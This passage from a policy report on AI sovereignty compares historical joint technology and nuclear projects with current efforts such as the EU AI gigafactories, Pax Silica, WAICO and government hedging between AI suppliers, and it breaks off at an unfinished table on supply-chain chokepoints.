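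The EU's satellite navigation system, Galileo, succeeded despite American opposition. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object to its planned signals. The signals were so close to those planned for the American military's GPS that the United States could not have jammed Galileo in a war without also jamming its own system. EU ministers approved Galileo in March 2002. Under an agreement of June 2004, the EU met the American military's main concern by changing its signals so that the United States could jam them separately, and the two sides adopted compatible civilian signals.

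Paying for Galileo was harder. Private companies were supposed to cover two-thirds of the cost of launching and setting up the system, but GPS was free, so Galileo's revenue was uncertain. The bidders merged into one consortium, argued over who would do what and where, and wanted governments to bear the commercial risk. The partnership collapsed in 2007. The EU then paid €3.4 billion from its own budget, and Galileo began offering services in December 2016, eight years late.

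### What the successful projects shared

| | Who directed it | Who most needed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europa | Nobody with authority over the whole rocket | France | No satellite in orbit; cancelled in 1973 |
| Ariane | French space agency | France | About half of commercial launches in the 1990s |
| Urenco | One company under three governments | All three members | Somewhat under a third of world enrichment capacity |
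| Multilateral Force | United States | West Germany | No fleet |
| Galileo | European Commission, after 2007 | EU institutions and France | Worldwide service since 2016 |

Ariane, Urenco and Galileo each had a defined product and an owner or main payer that kept going when others hesitated. Ariane and Urenco also had paying customers, while Galileo needed public money because its competitor, GPS, was free. The member states could build the essential parts themselves, so the United States could object but could not stop them by withholding a component. Dividing the work among countries did not by itself ruin a project, since Ariane awarded contracts in proportion to each country's contribution and Urenco built a plant in each country. It was most damaging in ELDO, where each government also controlled its own stage of the rocket.

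Delay mattered less in these cases than it does in AI. Ariane first flew more than six years after the package deal and still found a market, because satellite launchers improved slowly.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

In EU usage, an AI gigafactory is a data centre with tens of thousands of advanced chips for training and running models. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it wanted €20 billion for gigafactories. It opened the tender on 30 July 2026, more than half a year late, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. It offered up to €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from national budgets, and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors. Companies will build and run up to seven sites, and the EU and 18 member states will support them by buying computing time through EuroHPC, the EU's joint organisation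 for supercomputers.

Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* gives the terms:

| | Medium sites (up to four) | Large sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum processors, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum processors, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Additional EU money per site, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |

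Briefing slides on the Polish government's website, gov.pl, give the minimum in Nvidia H100 equivalents, so seven sites would have at least 220,000 at first and 600,000 later. The EU would contribute at most €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Only the €1 billion is firm, since the rest depends on the EU budget from 2028, which governments have not yet agreed, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays reporting by the news site Reporter. The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). With matching national money, a large site could count on at most €400 million of public funds in the first phase, a tenth of the expected cost or less.

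Companies had until 12 November to bid. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of November it extended the deadline for the large sites again, to 30 December. It still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The winners would have up to 18 months to begin operating, so the first sites are unlikely to open before mid-2028.

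Several groups are preparing bids. Spain's government has joined Telefónica, Santander and other companies in one group. The telecoms firms Telia and Nokia lead another that wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. In Germany, Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have reportedly left a group led by the builder Hochtief, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*, which cites Handelsblatt.

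The main doubt is whether there will be enough customers. Industry experts told Reporter that few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender requires an equal split between training and running models, but the experts put demand at about 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running them. They also pointed out that public money covers only chips, not buildings, staff or electricity. Deutsche Telekom's experience suggests that the tender's terms are part of the problem. Its own AI data centre in Munich is sold out and it is adding chips there, but its chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for an EU bid because he expects too little use under the tender, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*. Galileo's private partners also wanted the public to bear the risk of weak demand, and the EU ended up paying for the whole system.

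EuroHPC JU (2026) expects the programme's sites to be spread across at least seven member states, which helps governments justify the expense at home but makes it harder to use all 600,000 processors for one training run. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the chips remain American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. A gigafactory would therefore protect a European developer if an American cloud company cut off its service, but not from US export controls.

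### Canada, Germany and shared computers

Canada and Germany launched a Digital Alliance in December 2025. On 14 February 2026 their digital ministers signed a declaration of intent on AI and founded a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which they want other trusted partners to join. The two countries plan to improve computing infrastructure, speed up research and its commercial use, and train specialists, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Le Canada et l'Allemagne signent une déclaration d'intention commune* (2026). A declaration of intent is a weaker commitment than the package deal of 1973, in which governments agreed who would pay for each project.

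Companies have gone further. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Cohere und Aleph Alpha wollen deutsch-kanadische KI bauen* (2026), Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they would merge, with about €500 million in financing from the Schwarz group, which owns Lidl. The Canadian government later took a stake in Cohere. The merged company has a single management, which ELDO lacked, but its financing is about a tenth of the estimated cost of one gigafactory.

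Canada also joined EuroHPC in 2026. Its researchers and companies can now apply for time on Jupiter, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 AI chips, while Canada spends C$890 million on its own public supercomputer. The government expects to choose an operator for that machine early in 2027, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. EuroHPC is the most developed form of pooling in AI. It has 39 participating states and a budget of €8.2 billion, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. But it divides computing time among many users, and nobody has asked it to train a frontier model.

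### A joint frontier laboratory

Several authors want states to build AI together. Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers". They project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computers for the 2028 run will cost $20.6 billion. They argue that no single middle power could sustain such spending without something like a war economy, but that a group could.

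In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. His estimate is much higher because it also includes the computing power a laboratory needs for experiments, for refining models after the main training run and for running its own coding agents. He assumes 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would draw 5–6 gigawatts and cost $275–300 billion, including data centres. Buying existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere would cost another $25 billion. Leicht says he is not an expert on chips and claims only that his estimate is the right order of magnitude. Even so, the EU's seven gigafactories at full minimum size would have only about 9 per cent of the computing power he assumes.

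Abecassis and colleagues would build partly on the gigafactories. In November 2025, they expected five sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but a year later the EU had not chosen a single operator. In response to the objection about cost, Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the best models for much less money. Leicht considers the low cost figures for Chinese models misleading because they cover only the final training run.

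The proposal is stronger on research talent. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number includes researchers who have already moved to American companies. They might be persuaded to return, but governments would have to match their salaries.

Members might also leave. Leicht expects Washington to offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls for leaving, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, have them pay most of the money in advance, and limit how soon a member could withdraw its share. France's promise to cover Ariane's cost overruns served a similar purpose, but no government has made such an offer for AI. Leicht accepts that some readers will take his essay as a plan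 and others as proof that the project is impossible.

Others have proposed forms of partnership that avoid some of these problems:

- **A laboratory led by the United States.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would pool money for training runs and the computers they need. American leadership would remove the risk of American opposition, but allies could end up like West Germany in the Multilateral Force, paying for a system that the United States controls.
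- **An "Airbus for AI".** An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls for a public-private laboratory that would train open-source models and give them away. Airbus, which France and West Germany founded in 1970, could repay government loans by selling aircraft. A laboratory that gave away its models would need another source of income or permanent subsidies.

Delay would hurt a joint AI laboratory more than it hurt Ariane. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for single-digit millions in 2026. A determined state can therefore always build an older model alone. Pooling resources is worthwhile only if the partners reach the frontier, and a coalition that spent two years negotiating sites and shares would have to catch up with models that did not exist when the talks began.

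### The Brookings plan

The Brookings plan of September 2026 would have Europe, Japan and South Korea pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power, testing and some data, and leave applications to national governments and companies. It abandons the goal of matching the leaders and would concentrate the shared work on AI for machines and critical infrastructure. Members could still run national projects and work with American or Chinese firms, but could not divert shared assets to them.

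The Brookings plan draws on two European precedents. Airbus had its own balance sheet, was responsible for delivering aircraft and had binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure, had a standards association but little capital, and no one was responsible for a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The plan therefore gives members access in proportion to their contributions, requires a supermajority for large spending decisions and leaves technical decisions to specialists. But it does not settle whether one company would be in charge, the point on which ELDO failed.

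The most useful idea in the Brookings proposal is to create demand through public purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 1 per cent of that to joint AI systems, suppliers would have €20 billion a year in orders to borrow against. That is twice the public money offered for the gigafactories over their whole term. Japanese and Korean suppliers could bid in Europe, and European ones in Japan and South Korea. World Trade Organization rules limit preferences for these suppliers, though Brookings thinks governments could use the security exceptions.

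The plan's cost is as large a problem as the one Leicht raises. Brookings expects the plan to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could provide tens of billions. It suggests a common European bond, but changes to the EU's long-term budget require every member's consent. Japan and South Korea also distrust each other over technology transfers.

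Washington might also object. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. The draft said members could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The State Department did not comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

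Brookings would begin with Noetra, a Japanese project that 44 companies and organisations have invested in. Noetra is developing models for robots and factories, and plans a general model around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. It already has money, a product and industrial customers among its investors. But its planned computers would use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, so even the most advanced part of the plan would depend on American export policy.

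## Hedging between suppliers and stopping short of a finished capability

Even with national and joint programmes, most states depend on foreign chips, fuel or parts. A government can reduce the danger of this dependence by hedging, or keeping more than one supplier, ally or path open so that it can bear the loss of one. In nuclear technology, some states also hedged through latency, acquiring the skills and plant to build a weapon without building one.

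### India's suppliers

India bought from both Cold War camps from the start. Britain supplied the fuel for India's first research reactor, which started up in 1956. Canada provided the second, and American, Canadian and French organisations then helped with power stations and an experimental fast reactor.

The space programme drew on as many countries. On 21 November 1963 Indian engineers launched their first rocket from a fishing village in Kerala. The rocket was American, the instruments were French, and a Soviet helicopter patrolled the range. In 1975 the Soviet Union launched India's first satellite free of charge, and NASA lent India a satellite to broadcast educational television to about 2,400 villages. Under a 1974 agreement, France shared the design of its Viking rocket engine in exchange for about a hundred person-years of work by Indian engineers. The Indian version still flies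 on the country's main launchers.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, its access to several suppliers softened the loss of any one. When Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, the Soviet Union sold India heavy water for the Rajasthan reactors. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for Tarapur, France took over. But the Soviet Union insisted on inspections, and France would not provide highly enriched uranium for India's fast reactor, so Indian chemists had to develop a plutonium fuel before the reactor could start up in 1985.

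The suppliers also began to act together. India's main suppliers all belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and after the group demanded full inspection in 1992, France stopped supplying Tarapur. China and later Russia sent some fuel, and Russia went ahead with two large reactors, arguing that Moscow had promised them in 1988. Otherwise India had to rely on its own poor uranium ore, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity for lack of fuel.

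The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export restrictions in September 2008 at Washington's urging, and India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. India soon bought uranium from Russia, France and Kazakhstan, but nuclear power still provides only about 3 per cent of its electricity. Before the exemption, buying from several countries had protected India when one supplier stopped selling, but not when the suppliers agreed to restrict sales together. Space suppliers had no such agreement until 1987, and India kept buying from both the Western and Soviet camps until the dispute over the cryogenic engine.

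### How close latency brings a state to a weapon

Enrichment gets easier as the uranium gets richer, because there is less unwanted uranium-238 to remove. If a plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, as is typical, making one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Reaching the 4 per cent needed for reactor fuel takes about 143 of these, or 74 per cent. From a stock at 60 per cent, such as Iran's in 2025, only 1 or 2 per cent of the work remains. A state with a commercial enrichment plant has therefore built most of what it needs to make weapons material, although it would still have to design and test a bomb.

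Japan has kept this option for half a century. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato declared in 1967 that Japan would not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Yet an internal foreign ministry paper of 1969 recommended keeping the economic and technical ability to make them, and shielding it from outside interference. Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and won American consent to separate plutonium from its spent fuel. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The 8.6 tonnes in Japan are under international inspection and would be enough for more than a thousand bombs, at the 8 kilograms per bomb that inspectors assume.

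Whether Japan planned this is disputed. The country had almost no oil, which gave its officials an ordinary reason to recycle nuclear fuel, and the political scientist Jacques Hymans has argued that power companies, local governments and regulators could each block a move to weapons. The 1969 paper shows that some officials valued the option, but the plutonium stock alone is little evidence of this, because recycling fuel for energy would have produced much the same stock.

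Sweden gave up its option to build nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s its military commanders wanted battlefield nuclear weapons, but the ruling Social Democrats were split. The government postponed the decision and allowed research on protection against nuclear attack, a policy it called "freedom of action". Scientists could learn a good deal about bomb design from this research. Sweden also planned reactors that would burn its own uranium and could have made plutonium for weapons. But power companies preferred reactors that ran on cheap enriched fuel from the United States, which came with inspections, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. In 2012 it sent its last 3.3 kilograms of separated plutonium to the United States. Disagreement at home first delayed the decision and then settled it. But Sweden had also lost its commercial reason to build plutonium-producing reactors,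 while Japan had one for keeping its plants.

### Bargaining with an unfinished weapon

Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a state bargains best with a middling nuclear capability. It has to convince the other side that it could build a bomb if its demands are refused and that it will stop if they are accepted. A state with a few research reactors can easily promise restraint but poses little threat, while a state with a large stock of weapons material has trouble convincing others that it will stop. Volpe places the best level around the point where a state is acquiring the ability to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

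Volpe tests this on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. North Korea fits well. In 1994 it had a working reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, and agreed to freeze them in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Iran also won concessions in 2015, when it limited its enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States left that agreement three years later. Volpe's theory concerns how believable the weaker state's promises are. Choosing the right level of capability can't stop the leading power from breaking the bargain, as it did with Iran.

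Latency might also deter attack. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Influence without Arms* (2024), gives three reasons why an enemy might hesitate: an attack could push the target to build a bomb, the target could finish one during a long war, and the enemy may not be certain that the target lacks one. He finds that latency strengthens deterrence and diplomatic influence, mainly for states that are plainly not seeking a weapon, but can set off arms races and preventive strikes when a state seems to be seeking one. The contrast between Japan and Iran fits this finding.

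Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They found that latent states gained few diplomatic or military benefits and faced more foreign pressure, including sanctions. Such results depend on what counts as latency, which can range from a laboratory that separates a few grams of plutonium to a commercial plant. States also don't acquire these facilities at random, so other factors may explain how they fare. Japan's long peace, for example, may owe more to American protection than to its plutonium.

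A state with AI engineers and its own computers is latent in a weaker sense, because the model it could train would be some way behind the leaders' models. Few leading powers would pay it to refrain from training one, so the capability is more useful as insurance against losing a supplier.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

Both leading powers have begun organising their AI partners into groups. The United States launched Pax Silica, an AI supply-chain partnership, in December 2025. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026, and 35 countries signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). The EU joined Pax Silica in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which 29 governments founded in Shanghai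 on 16 July 2026.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation under a founding agreement |
| Members include | Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, Australia, Israel, the UAE, the EU | Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Egypt, Laos |
| Offer | Investment projects and access to American technology for "trusted partners" | A say in AI standards, technical cooperation, help for poorer states |
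| Expectations | Coordinated policies on investment and sensitive technology; networks free from control by "countries of concern" | Common approaches to AI governance; few specific duties so far |

The Pax Silica declaration, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, says only that members "will endeavor" to give trusted partners the technology, and does not promise anyone chips or models. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a declaration of intent that adds no new semiconductor policy. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few tangible results after the June summit, among them a training programme with Stanford University and a customs project in Panama. Bean also notes that Canada and Mexico are missing from the group, but considers it the best available means of pursuing American aims.

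WAICO is newer still. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) describes its purposes as safe and inclusive AI, common approaches to governance and a smaller gap between rich and poor countries. Outside the organisation, China has already made official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to a count by AidData, a research laboratory at the American university William & Mary, reported by Business Standard. Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana are among the largest recipients.

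### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* names Kazakhstan as the only state in both, but the Astana Times also lists Qatar, a Pax Silica member, among WAICO's founders.

The two memberships continue what Kazakhstan calls its "multi-vector" foreign policy, under which it keeps practical relations with all the powers around it. Its government hopes that Pax Silica will bring investment and factories, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. It also hopes that WAICO will give it a voice in the rules, and Kazakhstan has offered to host the organization's first meeting and a regional office. Its uranium gives it some bargaining power, since it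 mined about 40 per cent of the world's supply in 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

Kazakhstan relies more on American suppliers than on Chinese ones. According to RUSI, both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models build on parameters that Meta published. The American developer Firebird plans a $10 billion data centre complex with 100,000 Nvidia processors. China supplies parts of several layers of the AI stack, and Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to Kazakh officials.

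Washington objected. In August Reuters described the draft State Department letter that told partners to avoid "duplicative initiatives". According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, the draft also said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and an American official summed up its message as "you can't have it both ways". By October the department had taken this position publicly, telling reporters that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The statement does not define substantive engagement, which leaves room for interpretation.

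Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups on 22 October, and work on the data centre site was continuing. On 15 November ten Pax Silica members signed a further declaration in San Francisco that defines the technologies and infrastructure they will protect together and includes plans for five working groups, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did Germany, the Netherlands or the EU, so its absence is weak evidence that it was being punished. Singapore may be a better test, because it signed a month after saying it was considering WAICO.

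The United States could punish Kazakhstan without expelling it. Kazakhstan is on one of the older American control lists, so every buyer there needs a licence for advanced AI chips, and a slow licensing decision could hold up the $10 billion project. Indonesia, a WAICO member outside Pax Silica, also wants to use both sides' technology, and buyers there now need licences too.

### Hedging without joining anything

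Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states". They delay commitments because nobody knows which AI systems, rules or alliances will last, and an early choice may lock them into the wrong ones. Much of this hedging happens through procurement, which attracts less notice than signing an agreement. Saudi Arabia's Humain runs a platform on a Chinese company's open model while buying Nvidia chips. Japan sides firmly with the United States on security, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects it to accept cheaper Chinese models for low-risk uses.

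Governments have three main technical hedges against dependence on one AI supplier. A ministry can use several vendors, sending requests through its own software so that it can switch to another company's model. It can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, and it can have domestic chips on which to run that copy. The last two depend on each other, since the ministry can't run a stored model without chips, and if it had only the chips, it would wait years for a model.

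Two vendors provide less protection if one government can stop both from supplying. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two American developers has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If 2 of the 5 percentage points come from the risk of an order covering both companies, the chance of losing both is at least 2 per cent, eight times as high. India faced the same problem when its suppliers adopted a common rule.

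A Chinese or French model therefore adds more safety than a second American one. But open models trail closed systems by five to twelve months, according to an estimate Tran cites. Outlook Business reports that China has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models. Such limits would not affect copies that users already hold, but they could end the supply of better ones. A ministry also has to check a foreign model for hidden faults and repair it without the developer's help.

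### A ministry loses its main provider

If a ministry with 20,000 staff uses one American company's hosted model and suddenly loses access, what it keeps depends mostly on where it stored its data and whether it had tested a replacement.

| Part of the system | Without preparation | With a tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, summaries, translation | Stop within hours | Resume the same day, somewhat worse |
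| A version of the model adapted to the ministry's work | Lost, because the provider holds it | Staff adapt an open model with the saved training examples |
| Search across documents | Fails, although the documents survive | Staff rebuild the index with a local model |
| Automated agents that handle cases | Stop, and may leave cases half finished | Staff take over, then restart simpler versions |
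| Finding flaws in the ministry's software | Falls back to weaker tools | Falls back to weaker tools |

Many search systems use a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and find answers by comparing those lists with one made from the user's question. The same model has to convert both, so once the provider withdraws it, the ministry can no longer compare its millions of lists with new questions. Buyers can easily miss this dependence. Converting the documents again with another model is not difficult, but staff need the original documents and a working system to do it.

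Running the fallback domestically is affordable for office work. If each of the ministry's 20,000 officials makes 30 requests a day and each answer is about 500 tokens (fragments of words), the model must generate 300 million tokens a day. Spread over eight hours, that is about 10,400 a second, and perhaps 31,000 at busy times. If a server with eight H100 chips generates 2,000 tokens a second, a cautious assumption for a large open model, the ministry needs 16 servers, or 128 chips. South Korea gave each team in its national competition about four times as many. Agents that work for hours on a task use far more tokens. If they raised the volume twentyfold, the ministry would need about 2,500 chips, so it would probably have to reserve agents for urgent work during a cut-off.

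If Washington also stopped chip sales, the ministry could keep running its servers but not add more. The worst case is that the model provider also hosts the ministry's files, because the ministry could then lose both. Keeping a copy of the files at another site is the cheapest protection.

Chatham House recommends that governments that hedge require suppliers' systems to work together, set aside money for emergencies and negotiate alternative contracts in advance. It warns that dependence can build up unnoticed as an organisation adopts one company's data formats and connections. Spreading purchases across American, Chinese and European suppliers can also make all of them suspicious. Chatham House thinks hedging suits technically strong states that face no immediate threat to their existence, such as Singapore and Japan.

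### Choosing a side as a bet

Chatham House describes alignment with one leading power as a bet that that power "will remain both willing and able to provide access". But a state that aligns can get the best technology quickly, without paying to develop it or to combine rival systems, and Chatham House considers this the most rational choice for some states with acute security threats or few engineers. It cites the UAE, which used its money, energy and location to bargain for data centres and models.

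AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that whether other states need to choose a side depends on how the United States and China treat AI. If the two leaders treat it mainly as a product to sell, other states can buy from both. If they treat it as a weapon and share it only with a trusted circle, a state must pick a patron, become hard to replace and prove that it can stop leaks. The hardest case is if the United States guards the best models while China spreads cheaper ones widely. A state that takes the cheaper offer could then be shut out of the best models just when they become essential to its defence or industry.

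In 2026 the United States took some steps to guard its technology, but its partners did not always benefit from their loyalty. The June directive cut off allies and non-allies alike. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco declaration on the day the Commerce Department issued the rule requiring licences for most chip sales to Singapore. The UAE did better, though it may have to give up control of G42. Britain, Japan and Poland can buy chips without a licence, but Kenya can too.

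The bet looks soundest for a state that depends on American troops, because it would lose far more than AI in a break with Washington. Britain could gain little from joining WAICO that would make up for offending the United States. Even such a state can keep an open model and a few hundred chips, since neither requires joining a Chinese organisation. Kazakhstan, which lies between Russia and China and has no American security guarantee, has more reason to stay in both groups for as long as Washington lets it.

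## Controlling something the leaders need

Hedging makes the loss of a supplier bearable, but a state that supplies the leading powers with something they can't do without may be able to make them reluctant to cut it off. Chatham House's example of influence through specialisation is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 1944 Belgium similarly controlled the richest uranium mine in the world.

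### When a supplier has leverage

A supplier has leverage only if the buyer has few other sources and would need years to create one. The supplier's government must also have legal control over the supply, because otherwise a company or a third state decides whether to restrict it. The government must also be able to withstand retaliation, which may target something unrelated to the product. A buyer that also provides the supplier's defence can counter almost any threat by threatening to withdraw that protection.

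Economists have long studied how one country's dependence on another's goods gives the seller power. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look instead at the networks that carry money, data and parts around the world. Firms prefer to connect to those that already have the most connections, so a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it and can shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

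Farrell and Newman add that a state needs suitable laws and institutions to use a hub. In their account, the United States could make American internet companies hand over data but had no domestic means to order them to cut off another country. Their argument also does not cover ordinary commodities with many sellers, because buyers can go elsewhere.

A state does not necessarily control a hub on its soil. Banks arrange international transfers through SWIFT, a messaging service based in Belgium. In November 2018, after Trump restored American sanctions on Iran, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks even though the European Union opposed the sanctions. The United States could threaten SWIFT and the banks that own it with penalties in the American financial system, and those penalties mattered more to them than European objections.

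### Uranium from the Congo

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, 68 per cent came from the Belgian Congo, where the Belgian company Union Minière owned the Shinkolobwe mine.

Belgium gave up most of its freedom to bargain before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. On 26 September 1944, three weeks after the liberation of Brussels, its foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, proposed the final terms of a secret agreement in a letter to the American ambassador in London. Belgium promised the United States and Britain 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide (about 1,560 tonnes) under a contract, and first refusal on all Congolese uranium for ten years after it. The two governments would help to reopen the mine and would let Belgium share "on equitable terms" if they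 used the ore for commercial energy. Belgium could not use its own ore for energy without their consent. According to State Department records, only a few of the highest Belgian officials knew of the agreements in 1947.

The United States depended most on Congolese uranium in the following years. In 1947 it received 1,440 tons of uranium concentrate from the Congo, 137 from Canada and none from its own mines, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*, an extract from the book *Spies in the Congo*. In 1951 the Congo still supplied 2,792 of 3,686 tons.

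That year Belgium asked for a larger share of the proceeds. The United States and Britain replied, in the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*, that uranium had no world market, so the only fair price was the cost of production plus a profit. The price had already risen from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40, including a 90-cent export tax for the Congo. The two governments offered another $8 million over four years for Belgian atomic research, equivalent to about 40 cents a pound. They declined to pay for social programmes in the Congo and pointed out that American bombs protected Belgium too.

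Belgian officials answered that a cost-based price made sense only for materials that buyers could easily replace. In the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, they noted that Washington was paying $2 to $2.50 a pound more for ore from Colorado. On expected deliveries of 20 million pounds, the difference came to $40–50 million, five or six times the American offer. They asked for a higher tax but did not threaten to withhold ore. Belgium relied on American aid and, through NATO, on American protection, so a threat would have been hard to believe.

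The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, soon approved a memorandum that increased the Congo's revenue and promised Belgium technical help. Belgium opened a nuclear research centre at Mol, where its first reactor started up in May 1956, ahead of most of Western Europe. But when reactors became a business, Belgian firms could not compete with larger foreign ones. In 1968 the minister for science policy, Theo Lefèvre, doubted that Belgium would have spent so much if it had known this.

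The Congo received less, and its people had no part in the talks. Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the colony, represented its interests. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951), he insisted that uranium was a Congolese asset and that all of the existing tax was spent there. He also thought the colony could properly use the increase to pay for research in Belgium, though a British delegate doubted that this would help the Congo. The World Bank lent Belgium $70 million to improve Congolese transport, which helped the ore trade. According to NucNet's *Going Nuclear*, the United States also helped build Africa's first reactor, a research unit in what is now Kinshasa, in 1958. The mine also put the Congo in danger, since American commanders planned to seize parts of it if the Soviet Union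 occupied Belgium.

Meanwhile the Atomic Energy Commission was paying to end its dependence. It guaranteed prices to American miners, offered bonuses for new discoveries and opened its own ore-buying stations. The programme, described in *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Concentrate Procurement*, ran from 1947 to 1970. American uranium output rose from 0.36 million pounds in 1949 to 35.3 million in 1960, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. New processing methods also made poorer ore usable. By 1958 American and Canadian mines supplied three-quarters of the uranium the United States received. That year officials told Belgium that they would probably stop buying Congolese uranium when the contract expired at the end of 1960.

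In 1959 American businessmen asked Patrice Lumumba, soon to be the Congo's first prime minister, whether the United States would keep its access to Congolese uranium. He replied that the two countries should make their own agreements. The Congo gained legal control of its uranium at independence in June 1960. By then Union Minière had sealed the mine with concrete and Washington no longer needed the ore, so the uranium gave the new government little leverage.

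Canada also had little protection as a supplier, although it was a friendly neighbour and sold the United States far more. According to Nuclear Engineering International, American mines provided 62 per cent of all uranium the Commission ever bought, and Canadian mines 23 per cent. In 1959 the Commission declined to use its options to buy more Canadian uranium, and most of the mines at Elliot Lake in Ontario closed within a few years.

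### What the AI leaders buy from others

Non-leading states dominate several stages of the AI supply chain. The replacement times below are rough estimates based on how long similar efforts have taken.

| Supply | Share | Time to replace | Can the host government act alone? |
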